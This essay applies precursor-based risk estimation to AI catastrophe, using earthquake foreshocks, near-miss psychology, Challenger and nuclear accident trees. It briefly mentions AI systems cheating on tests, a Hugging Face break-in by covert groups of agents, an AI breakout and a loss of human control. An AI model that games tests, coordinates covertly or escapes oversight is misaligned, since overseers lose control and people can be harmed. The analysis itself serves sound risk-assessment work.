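Seismologists can't list the parts of a fault, so they rely mostly on counting past earthquakes. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (Jones, 1985) measured how often an earthquake was a foreshock, meaning that a larger main shock soon followed nearby. The chance of a main shock of at least magnitude 5 was under 1% after an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more, and 6.5% (±2.5 points) after one of magnitude 5 or more.

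Jones also found that even a magnitude 3 earthquake briefly raises the danger nearby by several orders of magnitude. If the chance of a main shock in a certain place over the next few days is normally 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), and a magnitude 5 earthquake raises it to 6.5%, the risk is 650 times as high, but there is still a 93.5% chance that no main shock will follow.

An increase this large is possible only because the starting probability is so small. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% could raise it at most 20-fold. But the example shows that a highly informative sign can still usually be a false alarm. A seismologist who issues a warning after every magnitude 5 earthquake will be wrong roughly fourteen times out of fifteen, even if every warning is justified.

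The main shock is most likely in the first hour, and the risk then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. After a day, the risk per hour is about a twenty-fourth of what it was after one hour. No such pattern is known for AI incidents, so it is much harder to say how long a quiet period should last before an estimate returns to its old level.

Foreshocks seem more predictive to people who study only large earthquakes. In Jones's *Foreshocks (1966-1980) in the San Andreas system, California*, 7 of 20 main shocks (35%) had a foreshock within a day and five kilometres. That percentage is the chance that a main shock had a foreshock, which is several times the chance that a possible foreshock will be followed by a main shock.

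More sensitive searches can widen this gap. PreventionWeb's *USA*, a research brief, describes a study of more than 1.8 million southern California earthquakes that found foreshocks before nearly three-quarters of main shocks. Other researchers, using different definitions, have found lower shares. A catalogue that includes more faint foreshocks also includes more faint earthquakes that lead to nothing, so the high figure, even if correct, doesn't mean that small earthquakes are twice as useful for forecasting. Similarly, a search through millions of AI records after a disaster would probably find early signs, but most of them would also appear in the records of systems that never caused a disaster.

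*Foreshocks, aftershocks, and earthquake probabilities* (Jones, 1994) considers a fault that is already having aftershocks from another earthquake. Each new tremor is then less likely to be a foreshock, because ordinary tremors have become more common. But the first earthquake may also have made a large one on the fault more likely, which would raise that probability again. Both effects could apply to AI. If cheating on tests becomes routine, one more case is weaker evidence of anything unusual, but routine cheating might itself make a serious accident more likely.

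The longest test of these methods took place at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault. Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) divided the rate of foreshocks of a given size by the rate of all earthquakes of that size. For example, if foreshocks of that size occur once every 50 years and earthquakes of that size occur once every five years, each such earthquake has a 10% chance of being a foreshock. After eight years the USGS lowered its long-term probability of the main shock and raised its estimate of how common ordinary tremors were. Either change alone lowers the chance that a tremor is a foreshock. The main shock came in 2004, more than a decade later than expected and with no clear foreshock.

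### How people read a near miss

The NRC's analysts don't count good luck as evidence of safety, but most people do. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers treat a near miss as a success and so feel safer after it.

Dillon and Tinsley had people control a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on through a likely storm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. They told only one of two groups that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the other.

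A rover with a 40% chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so three escapes would be a reason to suspect that the true rate was lower. But both groups accepted the 40% figure, and the people who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with it. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. A near miss can lower the felt risk without changing the calculated risk.

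Near misses don't always have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became less careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Both descriptions can fit the same event. A reader told that the Hugging Face break-in did little harm may feel reassured, while one told that the same behaviour in a hospital could have killed people may feel alarmed, even though each could work out what the other was told.

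The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best-known case of precursors lowering people's concern. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had found scorched or eroded O-rings after several earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely, and managers gradually accepted the damage.

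Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised how officials had interpreted one of these cases. Gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode at all. Any erosion was very unlikely if the joint worked as intended, so even a little should have been strong evidence that it didn't.

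Feynman also reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3 in the managers' favour. The safe flights were therefore almost no help in choosing between the two estimates, even though they felt like strong proof of safety.

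The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stop the O-rings from sealing properly. The discussion focused on past flights with O-ring damage, which had happened in both warm and cool weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage, which revealed a link with temperature. All four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F or lower had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

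### Without completed disasters to count

Seismologists could check their foreshock probabilities because large earthquakes kept happening. Nuclear engineers had only one severe accident to check against, and they argued about the total for years. No AI catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes has happened, so nobody can measure what share of break-ins lead to one.

The lack of an agreed accident tree is an even greater difficulty. A reactor has known parts, and engineers can test a pump many times to see how often it fails. But Minogue warned that estimates become less reliable towards the end of the tree, where they depend more on extrapolation than on observation. He considered the overall rate of core damage the least reliable result of the precursor study. On an AI tree, estimates for the stages between a break-in and human extinction would depend almost entirely on extrapolation,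 and Carlsmith and Soares disagree even about the probability of the earlier stages.

Nuclear trees have also left out important branches. The NRC did not add earthquakes to all its plant models until 2017, six years after an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. By 2024 most of the models still didn't include fires or floods inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire has the highest probability on the NRC's list of precursors. Analysts had to assess those fires and floods separately.

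Sattison advises that if analysts can't place an event anywhere on the tree, the tree may be inadequate, and this applies to AI too. The large, covert groups of agents in the Hugging Face attack surprised one investigator, which suggests that some people's lists of possible accidents were too short. Such an incident is a reason to trust a precise estimate less, especially a very low one.

AI systems also change much faster than reactors. A nuclear plant may run for decades with the same basic design, yet repairs and retraining made the 1970s accident rate obsolete within a few years. AI companies release new models every few months. By the time anyone has counted enough incidents to estimate a failure rate, the company may have replaced the model with one that could be better behaved, more capable or both.

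Parts of the method would still work for AI. METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically, and these logs would resemble the reports that nuclear plants have to file. Analysts could select incidents by fixed rules and avoid counting luck as a safeguard. Researchers can also measure rates for individual branches of an accident tree. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, it measured how often each model took severely harmful actions. With similar tests of monitoring and emergency shutdowns, analysts could estimate the chance that a breakout would do, say, a billion dollars of damage before anyone stopped it. They would still have to rely on judgement to estimate the chance that damage on that scale would grow into a permanent loss of human control.
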